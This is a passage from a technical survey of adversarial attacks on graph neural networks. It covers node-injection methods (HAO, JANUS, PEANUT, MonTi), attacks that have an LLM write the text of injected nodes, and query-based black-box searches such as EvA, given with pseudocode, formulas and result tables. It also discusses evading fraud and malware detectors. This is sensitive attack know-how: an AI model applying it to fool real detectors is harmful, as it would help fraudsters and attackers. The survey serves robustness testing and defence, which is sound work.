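The toy example shows why this works if every node also has a second feature, which the model ignores. The target and its neighbours all have features (1, 2), and the defence removes any edge with a cosine similarity of 0 or less. An injected node with features (−4, 0) has a similarity of −0.45 to the target, so the defence removes its edge. A node with features (−4, 4) has a similarity of 0.32, so it keeps its edge. The sum of the first feature still falls from 3 to −1, and the prediction flips. Because the filter and the classifier weight the features differently, the attacker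 can choose features that pass the filter and still change the prediction. Real models rarely ignore a feature completely, so in practice making the injected node more similar to the target weakens the attack somewhat.

HAO works with different ways of choosing edges. In this setting, PGD chooses edges at random and optimises the features. AGIA alternates between optimising the features for the current edges and optimising the edges as fractional weights, then keeps the $b$ strongest edges at each new node. ATDGIA is an adapted version of TDGIA that favours low-degree targets that the model still classifies correctly but with little confidence.

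All of these attacks use a three-layer GCN as a surrogate, and the victim trains on a clean graph without the test nodes. The table gives the accuracy of the best homophily defender against each attack, first without HAO and then with it.

| Attack | Cora | Cora, HAO | Citeseer | Citeseer, HAO | ogbn-arxiv | ogbn-arxiv, HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | – | 74.9% | – | 70.8% | – |
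| PGD | 83.1% | 52.6% | 74.7% | 69.1% | 68.2% | 55.4% |
| AGIA | 83.4% | 47.2% | 74.7% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 59.3% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 57.0% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| ATDGIA | 83.1% | 42.2% | 74.7% | 61.1% | 67.0% | 45.6% |
| MLP, for comparison | 61.8% | – | 65.6% | – | 52.5% | – |

With HAO, every attack in the table lowers the best defender's accuracy below the MLP's on Cora, and TDGIA and ATDGIA do so on all three graphs. Without HAO, the attacks lower it by less than 3 points on Cora and by almost nothing on Citeseer, so testing only without HAO would wrongly suggest that removing dissimilar neighbours is a sufficient defence.

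Chen and colleagues also tested robust models combined with adversarial training or layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation. Under the most damaging HAO attack on Cora, the best combination classified 75.3% of the test nodes correctly, 12 points below its clean accuracy but well above the MLP's accuracy. However, the HAO attacks used an ordinary GCN as a surrogate, so an attack designed against one of these combinations could do more damage.

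HAO can also work when the attacker has fewer targets and adds relatively few edges. Chen and colleagues attacked 800 chosen nodes in a Reddit network of 233,000 by injecting 300 new nodes, which added edges equal to 0.26% of the original number. Adding HAO to one of the attacks lowered the best homophily defender's accuracy on those targets from 92.4% to 46.8%. The best combined defence's accuracy never fell below 84.9% on the same graph.

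Adding HAO to an attack reduces the damage it does to an undefended model, and a larger $\lambda$ reduces it further. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 is therefore best for an attacker who knows that the operator uses no filter. But averaged over all the models tested on Cora, defended and undefended, adding HAO lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points.

The constraint also helped on Chameleon, the Wikipedia network where linked pages often belong to different classes, lowering the accuracy of homophily defenders by up to 25 points. This is consistent with how HAO measures homophily, which is by the similarity of features rather than labels. Chameleon's average homophily by that measure is 0.62, slightly above Cora's 0.59.

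### JANUS: one node and one edge

HAO rewards similarity to a node's immediate neighbours, but many injected nodes that each look normal may still form an unusual pattern together. *JANUS*, from 2025, tries to make the injected nodes realistic both locally and across the graph. It trains a generator that takes the area around a target node as input, generates a new node's features, then samples an edge for it. A second network learns to tell altered graphs from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. The generator also receives a code representing broad structural patterns, and an extra loss trains it to produce structures from which another network can recover the code.

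To encourage local realism, the method penalises the generator using optimal transport, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. The penalty compares the features of the injected nodes with those of well-connected nodes near the target. For a single injected node, the paper's formula reduces, apart from some smoothing, to the squared distance between its features and those of the most similar of these nodes.

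The attack is black-box because it doesn't use the victim's gradients, but it does need the probability the victim assigns to the correct class. The generator learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the rise in the victim's loss on the target, which is calculated from that probability, plus a bonus when the prediction flips. A service that returns only labels therefore wouldn't provide enough information. Training can run for 10,000 rounds, and the paper doesn't report the number of queries.

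In the main experiment, the attacker can inject one node with one edge for each target. The victim is a two-layer GCN, and the table shows the percentage of targets the GCN misclassifies. G2A2C is an earlier reinforcement-learning attack from 2023.

| Dataset | Features | No attack | TDGIA | G2A2C | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Discrete | 19.1% | 31.2% | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Citeseer | Discrete | 25.1% | 44.2% | 50.3% | 66.9% |
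| Amazon Photo | Discrete | 17.8% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 41.0% |
| Pubmed | Continuous | 21.9% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 89.5% |
| Wiki CS | Continuous | 18.3% | 84.2% | 86.1% | 91.8% |
| OGB-Products, subset | Continuous | 23.2% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 98.6% |

The type of feature seems to matter more than the choice of attack. Over eight datasets, JANUS caused an average error rate of 54% on the four with discrete features and 90% on the four with continuous ones. Degree doesn't explain this difference. The average node has more edges in Wiki CS (37) than in Amazon Photo (31), yet one extra neighbour fooled the model on 92% of the targets in Wiki CS and only 41% in Amazon Photo. This fits the toy example, where a single node can outweigh any number of neighbours if its features are unconstrained enough. JANUS penalises continuous features that are far from those of real nodes but sets no hard limit on them.

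The results against defences are harder to interpret because two tables in the same paper give different figures for JANUS. In one, the attacker injects 1,000 nodes with two edges each into Citeseer, which adds 30% to its nodes and 42% to its edges. JANUS causes an error rate of 60.4% against GNNGuard and 50.5% against FLAG, a form of adversarial training, compared with 49.6% and 47.9% for TDGIA with HAO. In the other table, JANUS causes 56.7% and 46.8% against the same defences, with no indication of whether the budget was the same. JANUS therefore has a clear lead over TDGIA with HAO against GNNGuard, but its lead against FLAG is uncertain because its lower figure is below 47.9%.

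*JANUS* also claims that realism makes an attack more effective, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it somewhat reduces the damage to undefended models. On Citeseer, the error rate of an ordinary GCN was 43.2% when the generator was trained with reinforcement learning alone and 66.9% with the full method. Extra constraints can't improve the best possible attack, because an unconstrained attacker could always choose the same realistic node. The unconstrained search must therefore have missed much better attacks, and the realism terms probably helped by steering it towards a smaller and more useful set of nodes.

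The evidence favours JANUS for hiding injected nodes. On OGB-Products, an isolation forest, which is a standard method for finding outliers, ranked an injected node as more unusual than a real one 90% of the time when the attack was TDGIA with HAO. It did so 48% of the time for JANUS, about the same as guessing.

### PEANUT: nodes with no features

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) describes an attack that depends almost entirely on edges. The injected nodes' features can all be zero. In the toy model, such a node would have no effect because it would add nothing to the sum. With two rounds of message passing, however, it can collect its neighbours' data in the first round and pass the mixture back to all of them in the second.

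The mathematics is simple for a two-layer linear GNN, whose output is $Z=S^2X\Theta$. Here $S$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $\Theta$ holds the weights. Let $S_v$ hold the weights of the edges between existing and injected nodes. Squaring the enlarged matrix gives $S^2+S_vS_v^\top$ in the block for the existing nodes, so their outputs change by

$$Z'-Z=S_vS_v^\top H,\qquad H=X\Theta$$

The attacker wants to make this change as large as possible while the squared edge weights in $S_v$ sum to at most $\Delta^2$. The solution is

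$$S_v=\Delta\,u_1v^\top$$

where $u_1$ is the eigenvector of $HH^\top$ with the largest eigenvalue, and $v$ is any vector of length 1 with one entry per injected node. Roughly speaking, $u_1$ gives the largest weights to the nodes that share the strongest common pattern in $H$, and the injected nodes spread that pattern to the others.

An outsider doesn't know $H$, so Kohli and Sikdar use the model's outputs $Z$ instead. The attacker needs only one query, but it has to return the class scores of every node in the graph. The attacker calculates $u_1$, reverses its sign if most of its entries are negative, sets the remaining negative entries to zero and adds the nodes. The method doesn't train a surrogate or run a search, while other black-box methods such as QUGIA and TIRBA improve their injected nodes over many queries.

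The theoretical argument for replacing $H$ with $Z$ is loose because it treats an upper limit on the damage as the damage itself. The replacement still works well in practice. On Pubmed it changed the outputs more than the supposedly optimal version did, probably because the model normalises the edges again after the attack, a step the theorem leaves out.

The next table gives the loss of accuracy on Cora in percentage points. The victim is a linear GNN with a clean accuracy of 86.9%.

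| Injected nodes | G2A2C | ATDGIA | Random weights | PEANUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (1%) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 135 (5%) | 9.8 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 41.6 |
| 270 (10%) | 19.7 | 37.9 | 56.4 | 58.7 |

PEANUT does the most damage with larger budgets, but random weights come close and beat both established attacks. The budget counts squared weights, which can explain much of this. Whole edges have weight 1, so a budget of 663 allows 663 of them, but each weak edge uses far less of the budget. With 135 injected nodes and weights spread evenly over the graph, the attacker can create about 365,000 edges of weight 0.04. Their combined weight is about 15,000, almost three times that of all the edges in Cora. The average paper then receives more weight from injected nodes than from its own citations, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of attacks that use whole edges.

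If the attacker can write directly to the normalised matrix, two injected nodes are enough to lower accuracy on Cora by 59.2 points. This leaves an accuracy of 27.7% and an F1 score (averaged over the classes) of 6.2%, exactly what a model would get by assigning every paper to the same class.

The attack relies on software that accepts edge weights without checking them, so an operator whose graph contains only whole edges can reject any others. Kohli and Sikdar describe a version that uses whole edges, but leave improving it to future work. Filtering edges by feature similarity also helps. On Cora, with 135 injected nodes whose features were copied from real papers, removing edges with a Jaccard similarity below 0.05 reduced the accuracy lost to the attack to 0.4 points, but the filter lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points.

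Zero features aren't always the best choice for an attacker. GraphSAGE, a GNN that averages over neighbours, lost only 3.1 points on Cora when the attacker injected 135 nodes with zero features, because averaging gives weak edges little influence. It lost 54.5 points when the injected nodes had random features.

Some systems, such as traffic models in which edge weights represent distances between sensors, need weighted edges. PEANUT harmed these models too, but weights based on each node's degree often did more damage. The attack also works on whole graphs if the attacker can see the node representations before the model pools them. Injecting five nodes into each molecule roughly doubled the prediction error on two solubility-related datasets, ESOL and FreeSolv. Their molecules average only 13 and 9 atoms, respectively, so five extra nodes are a large change.

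### Several targets at once: fraud detectors

A fraud gang usually needs the detector to miss several accounts on the same graph. Attacking each account separately can waste nodes. Suppose two fraudulent accounts in the toy example each have a sum of 3. Separate attacks would inject two nodes with feature −4, but a joint attack can flip both accounts with one such node and two edges. In a GCN, the second edge lowers the injected node's weight at each account by 18%, but the node now affects two accounts, so its total effect rises by 63%.

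Choi, Kim and Whang study this problem in a paper on fraud gangs presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. Their attack, MonTi, uses a transformer to generate the features and edges of all the injected nodes at once. Most earlier methods add nodes or choose their features and edges in sequence, so they can't adjust early choices to fit later ones. MonTi also lets the number of edges differ between injected nodes. One new account might link to many of the gang's accounts, while another links to a single account whose classification is hard to change. New accounts can also link to each other, so one can affect a target through another.

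Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such an attack. If 2% of accounts are fraudulent, a detector that misses all of them is still 98% accurate. A tester should run the attack on all of the gang's accounts at once and report the share that the detector misses.

The operator's choice of features also limits the attacker. An attacker can copy an honest user's profile text into a new account, but can't give that account a five-year history. Experiments that let the attacker set every feature within its observed range will overstate the danger to a detector that relies on account age or past payments.

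### When the features have to be text

In many graphs, the nodes' features come from text. A program called an encoder turns a paper's abstract or a product description into a row of numbers. The attacks above set the numbers directly, but a real attacker can only post text, and most rows of numbers don't correspond to any text that a person would write.

Each node's features in ogbn-arxiv are an average of the embeddings of many different words, so they tend to have moderate values. An attacker who wants an extreme value would have to write a text that repeats a few words with extreme embeddings many times. In Cora, the features mark which words from a vocabulary of 1,433 appear in the text. To match a chosen row exactly, the attacker's text must contain every word marked 1 and none of the others.

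*Intruding with Words* (2024) examines the resulting trade-off between readable text and attack strength. Its word-based method, WTGIA, uses gradients to choose words for the new text and then asks a large language model (LLM) to write it, according to *Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Requiring more of the chosen words brings the features closer to the intended ones but makes it harder to write natural sentences. If the LLM is free to write naturally, it leaves out harmful words and adds harmless ones that dilute the attack. The chosen words may also lose their effect if the operator switches to a different encoder.

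WTGIA needs a surrogate too, and Lyu and colleagues found that both it and TDGIA succeeded much less often when the surrogate and the victim had trained on different data. Their own attack from June 2025, ATAG-LLM, doesn't choose a row of numbers in advance. An LLM writes several candidate texts, and the attacker picks the one least similar to the target and its important neighbours. The score for a candidate node $a$ and target $o$ is

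$$(1-\lambda)\cos(x_o,x_a)+\lambda\sum_{i}w_i\cos(x_i,x_a)$$

where the sum runs over nearby nodes, $w_i$ is the importance of node $i$ to the prediction, and $\lambda$ balances the two parts. Lower scores are better for the attacker.

The LLM writes candidate texts for the new node using three prompts. The first only requires text unlike the target's. The second adds examples to imitate, taken from existing nodes with low scores, and examples to avoid, taken from the target and its neighbours. The third requires keywords from the examples to imitate and excludes keywords from the examples to avoid. Each prompt is stricter than the one before, which makes the results more reliable but less varied. All three require text that fits the graph's general subject and one of its categories. The attacker then links the new node to the target and other important nodes, or only to the other nodes if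 the attacker can't reach the target directly.

Both methods need injected nodes to be similar enough to their targets to get past a homophily defender, even though ATAG-LLM looks for low similarity and HAO rewards high similarity. Lyu and colleagues found that random injected features stopped working against such a defender once their similarity to the target fell below a certain level. Texts copied from existing nodes worked better the less similar they were, even against the defender. Real text on the same general subject is probably never different enough to fall below that level. ATAG-LLM relies on its prompts to stay above it, whereas HAO includes similarity in its calculation.

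The attacker needs far less access than for JANUS. They know the true labels of a few test nodes and don't use the victim's outputs to design the attack. They still need a surrogate, but only a small one, trained on those labels to find out which neighbours are important. Lyu and colleagues tested the attack on two networks of Amazon products, one of history books and one of fitness items, where edges join items that customers often buy or view together. They report that it outperformed TDGIA, G2A2C and WTGIA. A fitness item's text is a title of about 22 words, compared with about 228 for a book's title and description, so the attacker has much less room to work with in the fitness network.

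Newer systems combine an LLM with a GNN, which gives the attacker two parts to fool. GraphTextack, presented at AAAI in 2026, attacks these systems by injecting nodes whose edges and text it chooses together. Its evolutionary search starts with a set of candidate injections, keeps the ones that score best, and combines and alters them to make the next set. This suits the problem because neither text nor edges can change by tiny amounts. Searching over both together also lets the attack find text that is harmful only next to particular neighbours, which an attacker who fixed the edges first could miss.

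## Attacking a model through its outputs alone

The attacker in *GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) has neither the victim model's parameters nor a surrogate model. Such an attacker can only submit altered graphs and study the model's outputs. The number of queries needed depends largely on whether each output contains class scores or only a label.

### What queries cost

The most direct method is to try every change. In a graph of 2,800 nodes, a target can gain or lose an edge to 2,799 others, so finding the best single change takes 2,799 queries that return class scores. An attacker who keeps the best change and repeats the search over the remaining nodes needs 2,799 + 2,798 + 2,797 + 2,796 = 11,190 queries for four changes. Nettack calculates about as many scores, but on a surrogate model that the attacker owns, so they take computing time but no queries to the attacked model.

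Companies that sell predictions often charge for each query, as Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*. At a tenth of a cent per query, the four greedy changes would cost about $11, which wouldn't stop many attackers. A limit of 100 queries a day would hinder them much more, because the same attack would take 112 days.

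Some systems are also harder to query than others. An attacker disguising a malicious program can send a malware detector one altered version after another, because each is a separate graph. The users of a social network all share one graph, which the operator controls, so an attacker testing a new edge has to create a real link, wait for the model to run, and remove it. Trying 2,799 edges this way would be slow and conspicuous.

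Operators don't have these problems when they test their own models, so an attack that needs a huge number of queries can be a good test even if no outsider could carry it out.

### EvA: a genetic algorithm over lists of edge changes

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, search for harmful edge changes with a genetic algorithm. This kind of algorithm starts with a population of random candidates and improves it by keeping the best, combining them and changing them at random. Dai and colleagues tried one as a baseline in 2018, but gradient attacks soon overtook it. EvA redesigns most of its parts:

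```
Input: graph (A, X), attacked nodes T with true labels y, model f, budget Δ

population ← 1,024 lists of Δ random pairs, each pair with an end in T

repeat 500 times:
    for each list, flip its pairs in A and measure f's accuracy on T
    keep the lists that give the lowest accuracy
    refill the population with new lists:
        draw two lists at random and take the better one as first parent
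        choose a second parent in the same way
        join alternating pieces of the two parents, cut at 30 random points
        with probability 0.01, replace each pair with a new random pair
            that has one end in T at a node f still classifies correctly

return the list that gives the lowest accuracy
```

A candidate's fitness is the model's accuracy on the attacked nodes, and lower is better. A genetic algorithm only has to rank its candidates, so it doesn't need a substitute loss with a useful gradient, as PR-BCD does. Cora ML has about 281 test nodes in these experiments, so accuracy changes in steps of about 0.36 percentage points, which is fine enough to tell good candidates from bad ones.

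Crossover builds a new list from parts of two old ones. With a single cut in the middle, the parents (3, 17, 42, 88) and (5, 21, 60, 91) produce (3, 17, 60, 91). Suppose changes 3 and 17 flip one node, while 60 and 91 flip another node in a distant part of the graph. Only the child contains all four changes, so it flips both nodes. This probably explains part of EvA's success in global attacks, where many changes affect separate nodes.

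Mutation introduces pairs that no parent has. Drawing them from the whole graph would waste many evaluations, because most pairs are too far from the attacked nodes to affect them. EvA therefore draws its first population and its mutations only from pairs with at least one end in the test set, which on Cora ML reduces the candidates from 3.9 million to about 750,000. This restriction excludes some useful changes between nodes near a target. Once a node is misclassified, mutation stops choosing it as a target, although new edges can still connect it to other attacked nodes.

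EvA saves memory by numbering all the node pairs in the upper triangle of the adjacency matrix and storing each candidate attack as a list of the pairs to change, by number. In a graph with nodes 0 to 3, the pairs 0–1, 0–2, 0–3, 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 get the numbers 0 to 5, so the list (1, 4) means changing 0–2 and 1–3. The length of the list keeps the number of changes within the budget. A 5% budget on Cora ML allows about 75 changes, so 1,024 candidates take up about 77,000 numbers. Storing a yes or no for every pair in every candidate would take 4 billion entries. A list may contain the same pair twice, but this only wastes one change.

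EvA also saves time by joining many altered copies of the graph into one large graph, with no edges between the copies, so the model can classify them all in a single pass. The model still has to classify every candidate, which comes to 512,000 altered graphs for 500 generations of 1,024 lists.

On large graphs, there are so many possible lists that the search makes little progress. EvA therefore splits the attacked nodes into groups and attacks one group at a time, starting each attack from the graph that the last one produced. Each group's share of the budget is proportional to its number of edges, but the attacker can't move changes from a group of robust nodes to a group of weak ones. On ogbn-arxiv, splitting the nodes lowered accuracy under a 5% budget from 65.2% to 51.6%, but it didn't help on Cora ML.

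### How much EvA adds

The preprint measures how much each improvement contributed. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN on Cora ML. The GCN's accuracy without an attack was 81.07%, and the test nodes were absent during training.

| Version of the search | 2% budget | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with cross-entropy as fitness | 80.28% | 78.86% | 76.86% | 75.08% |
| With targeted mutation | 76.65% | 72.52% | 68.75% | 65.33% |
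| With accuracy as fitness | 69.39% | 54.02% | 48.32% | 44.41% |
| With both (EvA) | 68.96% | 52.95% | 41.99% | 37.65% |

Most of the gain comes from the choice of fitness function. At a 5% budget, replacing cross-entropy with accuracy lowered the model's accuracy by almost 25 more points. Adding targeted mutation lowered it by only one more point at that budget, but by 6 to 7 at larger ones. Cross-entropy wastes changes, as it does in gradient attacks. The tanh margin worked much better than cross-entropy, though slightly less well than accuracy.

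The basic search may make older genetic algorithms look weaker than they were. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also report results for their own version of Dai and colleagues' algorithm, and these match the table's second row, not the first, to within 0.01 points. Against that version, EvA's advantage at a 5% budget is about 20 points instead of 26.

At this budget, EvA flipped about 79 of the 281 test nodes with about 75 changes. It can flip more nodes than it makes changes because changing an edge between two test nodes can flip both. The budget is a percentage of all edges that touch a test node. It allows nearly twice as many changes as the formula of Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, which gives about 40 at 5%, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

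The next table compares EvA with gradient attacks on a GCN. In the last two columns, the attacker also has a limit on changes at each node. Here, EvA ranks the changes in its current population by how often they occur, adds a little randomness to break ties, and accepts each change that fits within the limits. LR-BCD does the same with gradients.

| Dataset and budget | PR-BCD | EvA | LR-BCD | EvA with local limit |
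|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, 10% | 74.3% | 58.3% | 80.1% | 76.4% |
| Cora ML, 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 64.4% | 56.1% |
| Cora ML, 15% | 52.7% | 37.7% | 60.1% | 54.2% |
| Pubmed, 15% | 49.3% | 40.5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Without the local limit, EvA is clearly stronger in every row. On Cora ML, EvA with a 5% budget does as much damage as PR-BCD with 15%. The difference is even larger for the graph attention network (GAT). With a 15% budget on Cora ML, PR-BCD reduces GAT's accuracy to 39.9%, while EvA reduces it to 9.4%, which is worse than random guessing among seven classes.

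EvA's lead shrinks under the local limit, and LR-BCD is stronger on Pubmed, although Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe EvA as consistently better. Part of EvA's advantage may therefore come from concentrating changes at some nodes. This can't explain all of it, because EvA broke the local limits less often than PR-BCD when neither attack had to respect them. Both attacks made most of their changes at nodes with few edges, but EvA made more than PR-BCD at well-connected nodes and at nodes that the model classified with a large margin.

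EvA's lead over other attacks also depended on whether the test nodes were part of the training graph. When they were, EvA and the two attacks it was compared with all left a GCN on Cora ML with an accuracy between 58.7% and 60.8% at a 15% budget, so EvA led by at most about 2 points, compared with 15 in the inductive setting. Its lead was also smaller on Amazon Computers, a network of products that customers buy together, where it fell from 4.3 points at a 1% budget to 1.9 points at 10%. The preprint and the conference version, which Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR, both report an average additional drop in accuracy of about 11% compared with the best earlier attack.

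More computing power helps EvA more than it helps the gradient attack PR-BCD. Larger populations and more generations kept lowering the model's accuracy under EvA, while larger blocks and more steps barely improved PR-BCD. With less than a minute on Pubmed, the two performed about equally. On ogbn-arxiv with a 1% budget, PR-BCD was slightly stronger until EvA split the nodes into groups. Splitting the nodes also made PR-BCD considerably stronger, though still weaker than EvA, so a tester should do this with both attacks.

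In one experiment on ogbn-arxiv, the attacker controlled 1,000 randomly chosen nodes and targeted 1,500 others, much like someone who has bought 1,000 existing accounts. With a 1% budget, EvA lowered accuracy on the targets to 59.3%, compared with 64.9% for PR-BCD. With a 5% budget, the resulting accuracies were nearly equal, at 53.9% and 54.7%.

### What EvA needs from the model

EvA's global attack uses accuracy, which is calculated from the model's predicted labels and the true labels of the attacked nodes, so it doesn't need class scores. An operator usually has the true labels for a test set, but an outsider may not. The attacker could use the model's predictions on the clean graph instead. EvA would then look for the changes that alter the most predictions, including some that were wrong to begin with.

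The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. At 100 altered graphs a day, a full run of 512,000 would take 14 years. If the service also counts each node as a separate request, attacking 281 nodes would take about 144 million requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that making this many queries can be unrealistic and leave a version with fewer queries to future work. An outsider could instead run EvA on a surrogate and send only the final graph to the victim model, but the result would depend on how closely the two models agree.

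When the target is a single node, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so every unsuccessful list has the same fitness and the search cannot tell which ones are closer to succeeding. EvA instead uses the tanh margin in this case, which requires class scores. On Cora ML, with up to ten changes per target, it failed on 2 nodes, compared with 16 for PR-BCD.

PR-BCD outperformed EvA when the attacker could change only one edge, which shows that random search can miss the best change even when there are few options. Cora ML has 2,809 possible changes at a single node, so trying them all would find the best one with about 0.5% of the evaluations in a full EvA run. Two changes allow 3.9 million combinations, and an exhaustive search then needs more evaluations than EvA. A tester should therefore try every one-edge change first and use EvA for larger budgets.

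Any number computed from the model's outputs can serve as the search's fitness score, so it can also attack robustness certificates and conformal prediction, which outputs sets of labels with a guaranteed error rate.

### Fifty queries with class scores

An attacker with only a few dozen queries can't rank thousands of candidate edge changes. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) treats the attack as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only that action's reward. Here, an action is a set of edge changes at the target, and the reward depends on the class scores the model returns. The attacker knows the target's current neighbours and may make up to five changes. Each change also uses a random amount, between 1 and 5, of a total budget of 25.

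The attack stores a number between 0 and 1 for every possible neighbour in a vector $v$. In each round, it picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, adds a tiny step $\delta u$ to $v$, and makes the changes with the five highest values. One query gives the margin $L$ of the altered target. The attack then estimates a gradient and updates $v$:

$$\hat g=\frac{N}{\delta}\,L\,u,\qquad v\leftarrow\Pi\big(v-\eta\,\hat g\big)$$

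where $N$ is the number of nodes, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the budget. A large margin means that the model is still confidently correct, so the attack moves a long way from $u$. After a smaller margin it moves less. Over many random directions, these moves average out to the gradient, but a single estimate is very noisy. In a graph the size of Cora, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 to the true gradient.

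ZOO, an older method from image attacks, estimates the gradient by changing every entry slightly, one at a time. This takes $2N$ queries per round, or 5,416 on Cora, while the bandit attack needs one query per round. Wang and colleagues report that with 50 queries and the default limit of five edges, the bandit attack fooled a GCN and its linear version, SGC, on more than 80% of targets in three citation networks, and sometimes more than 90%. The reinforcement-learning attack of Dai and colleagues reached at most 80%. It needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for similar success, and its success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points lower with the same number of queries. On graphs made from images, where the attacker could change 15 edges, the bandit attack succeeded on about 60% and the reinforcement-learning attack on less than 53%.

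These results may depend less on the gradient estimate than they appear to. The settings given for node classification are $\eta=10^{-4}$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, and the projection limits every entry of $v$ to 0.3. On Cora, this makes a typical entry of $\eta\hat g$ about 5,200 times the margin. Unless the margin is already close to zero, each update overwrites everything stored in $v$ with the five lowest entries of a random vector. The attack then amounts to guessing five edges at random in each round.

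Random guessing could still succeed often. If a random set of five edges had only a 4.5% chance of flipping a target, an attacker who tried 50 sets would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. Many nodes in Cora flip after one or two well-chosen changes, and most randomly chosen neighbours belong to another class. The random baseline in the experiments changes randomly chosen pairs of nodes. In a more informative baseline, the attacker would try 50 random sets of five edges, all at the target, and keep the set that lowers the margin most.

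The theoretical guarantee is also inconclusive. Wang and colleagues prove that the total regret, or how much worse the chosen actions were than always making the best choice, grows no faster than $\sqrt N\,T^{3/4}$ over $T$ queries. The proof assumes a convex loss, which a GNN doesn't have. Dividing by $T$ bounds the average regret at about $\sqrt N/T^{1/4}$, ignoring constants. On Cora with 50 queries, this bound is about 20, but two margins can never differ by more than 2. Reducing the bound to 1 would take $N^2$, or 7.3 million, queries.

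SAM, a global attack from 2023, is also designed to save queries, but it selects edges using meta-gradients, as Metattack does. Its query counts therefore aren't comparable with those of an attacker who sees only class scores. Akhondzadeh and colleagues list it among several attacks that don't match the best gradient methods.

Injecting nodes makes the search larger because the attacker has to choose features as well as edges. On Cora, testing a new node's 1,433 word features one at a time takes 1,433 queries for just one choice of edges. QUGIA, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, narrows the search by choosing the new node's edges from the target's own connections. It then generates the features with a Bayesian method that updates its estimate of what works as query results arrive. TIRBA, from July 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to place one new node. Neither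 method needs a surrogate trained to imitate the victim, but both need new queries for each new victim.

### When the model returns only a label

In the toy example, a target with a sum of 3 needs four new −1 neighbours to flip. If an attacker who sees only labels adds them one at a time, the label doesn't change in the first three queries, and the attacker can't tell how close it is to flipping. The attacker can instead start with too many changes and work back. Adding 16, 8 or 4 neighbours flips the prediction, but adding 2 or 3 doesn't, so these five queries establish that four is the minimum. In a real graph, edges differ in their effect on the prediction, so the attacker also has to find out which ones to add.

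Mu and colleagues use this idea to attack graph classification. They give every pair of nodes a number, collect these in a vector $\Theta$, and treat $\Theta$ as a direction in which to move away from the original graph $A$. Moving a distance $\lambda$ in that direction changes every pair whose number reaches 0.5. The distance to the decision boundary is

$$g(\Theta)=\min\left\{\lambda>0 \;:\; f\big(h(A,\lambda\,\Theta/\|\Theta\|_2)\big)\neq y_0\right\}$$

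where $h$ makes the changes and $y_0$ is the correct label. A binary search finds this distance by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a graph that keeps its label and one that doesn't.

The nearest boundary doesn't always require the fewest edge changes. Take two directions for a graph with two possible changes, both reaching the boundary at a distance of 0.71. The first ends at (0.61, 0.35) and changes one edge. The second ends at (0.5, 0.5) and changes both. To favour the first kind, Mu and colleagues want to minimise the number of entries that reach 0.5. This number has no useful gradient, so they add up how far the entries are above 0.5 instead:

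$$p(\Theta)=\Big\|\operatorname{clip}\Big(g(\Theta)\,\frac{\Theta}{\|\Theta\|_2}-0.5\Big)\Big\|_1$$

The substitute isn't reliable. It scores the first direction 0.11 and the second 0, so choosing by these scores selects the direction that changes more edges.

The attack must start from an altered graph that the model labels differently. A random search over all pairs of nodes can take many queries, so the attacker first groups closely connected nodes into clusters. The attacker then tries random changes inside each cluster, then between pairs of clusters, and searches the whole graph only if these fail. On NCI1, a set of molecules, this method succeeded on 88% of graphs, compared with 59% for a search that used the whole graph from the start.

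The attack then improves the direction using only the sign of each change in $p$, averaging the signs for 100 random directions in each update. To compare a new direction with the current one, the attacker calculates, without a query, the point along the new direction where $p$ would equal its current value, and submits the graph at that point. If the label has changed, the boundary is closer and the new direction is better. This comparison takes one query instead of a binary search, which cut the total number of queries on IMDB, a set of networks of film actors, to 13.9% of what the attack would otherwise have used.

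A complete attack on GIN, a widely used graph classifier, took an average of 1,621 queries on COIL (graphs made from images), 1,800 on IMDB and 1,822 on NCI1. On COIL, it made the model misclassify 91.5% of graphs, with an average of 4.3 edge changes. The initial search alone used 175 queries and succeeded on 89% of graphs, with 8.9 changes. An attacker who accepts twice as many changes could therefore stop after about a tenth of the queries. On the other two datasets, the later stage did not reduce the number of edge changes in the same way, perhaps because it also succeeded on more difficult graphs.

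With a similar number of queries, the attack was stronger than Dai and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method. On IMDB at a 15% budget, it succeeded on 72% of graphs, compared with less than 40% for the older method. Mu and colleagues describe the budget as a share of the graph's edges, but their formula divides by the number of possible pairs of nodes, which allows many more changes. A typical NCI1 molecule has 30 atoms, 32 bonds and about 430 pairs of atoms, so a 20% budget allows around 86 changes. The successful attacks made far fewer, on average adding 13 bonds and removing one. Even so, adding 13 bonds produces a different molecule, and its correct label may have changed too.

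Checking submitted graphs can stop some of these attacks. Mu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise altered graphs, using examples from their own attack, but it missed 47.5% of the altered COIL graphs at a 20% budget. The classifier examined each graph separately. An operator could also compare each customer's submissions, since this attack sends more than a thousand versions of one graph.

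Akhondzadeh and colleagues say that the method doesn't scale to graphs with even a few thousand nodes, and that an attack with estimated gradients can at best match PR-BCD, which uses exact gradients. The second objection matters to a tester with full access to the model, but an outsider who receives only labels can't run PR-BCD on it.

### When the attacker can't query the model

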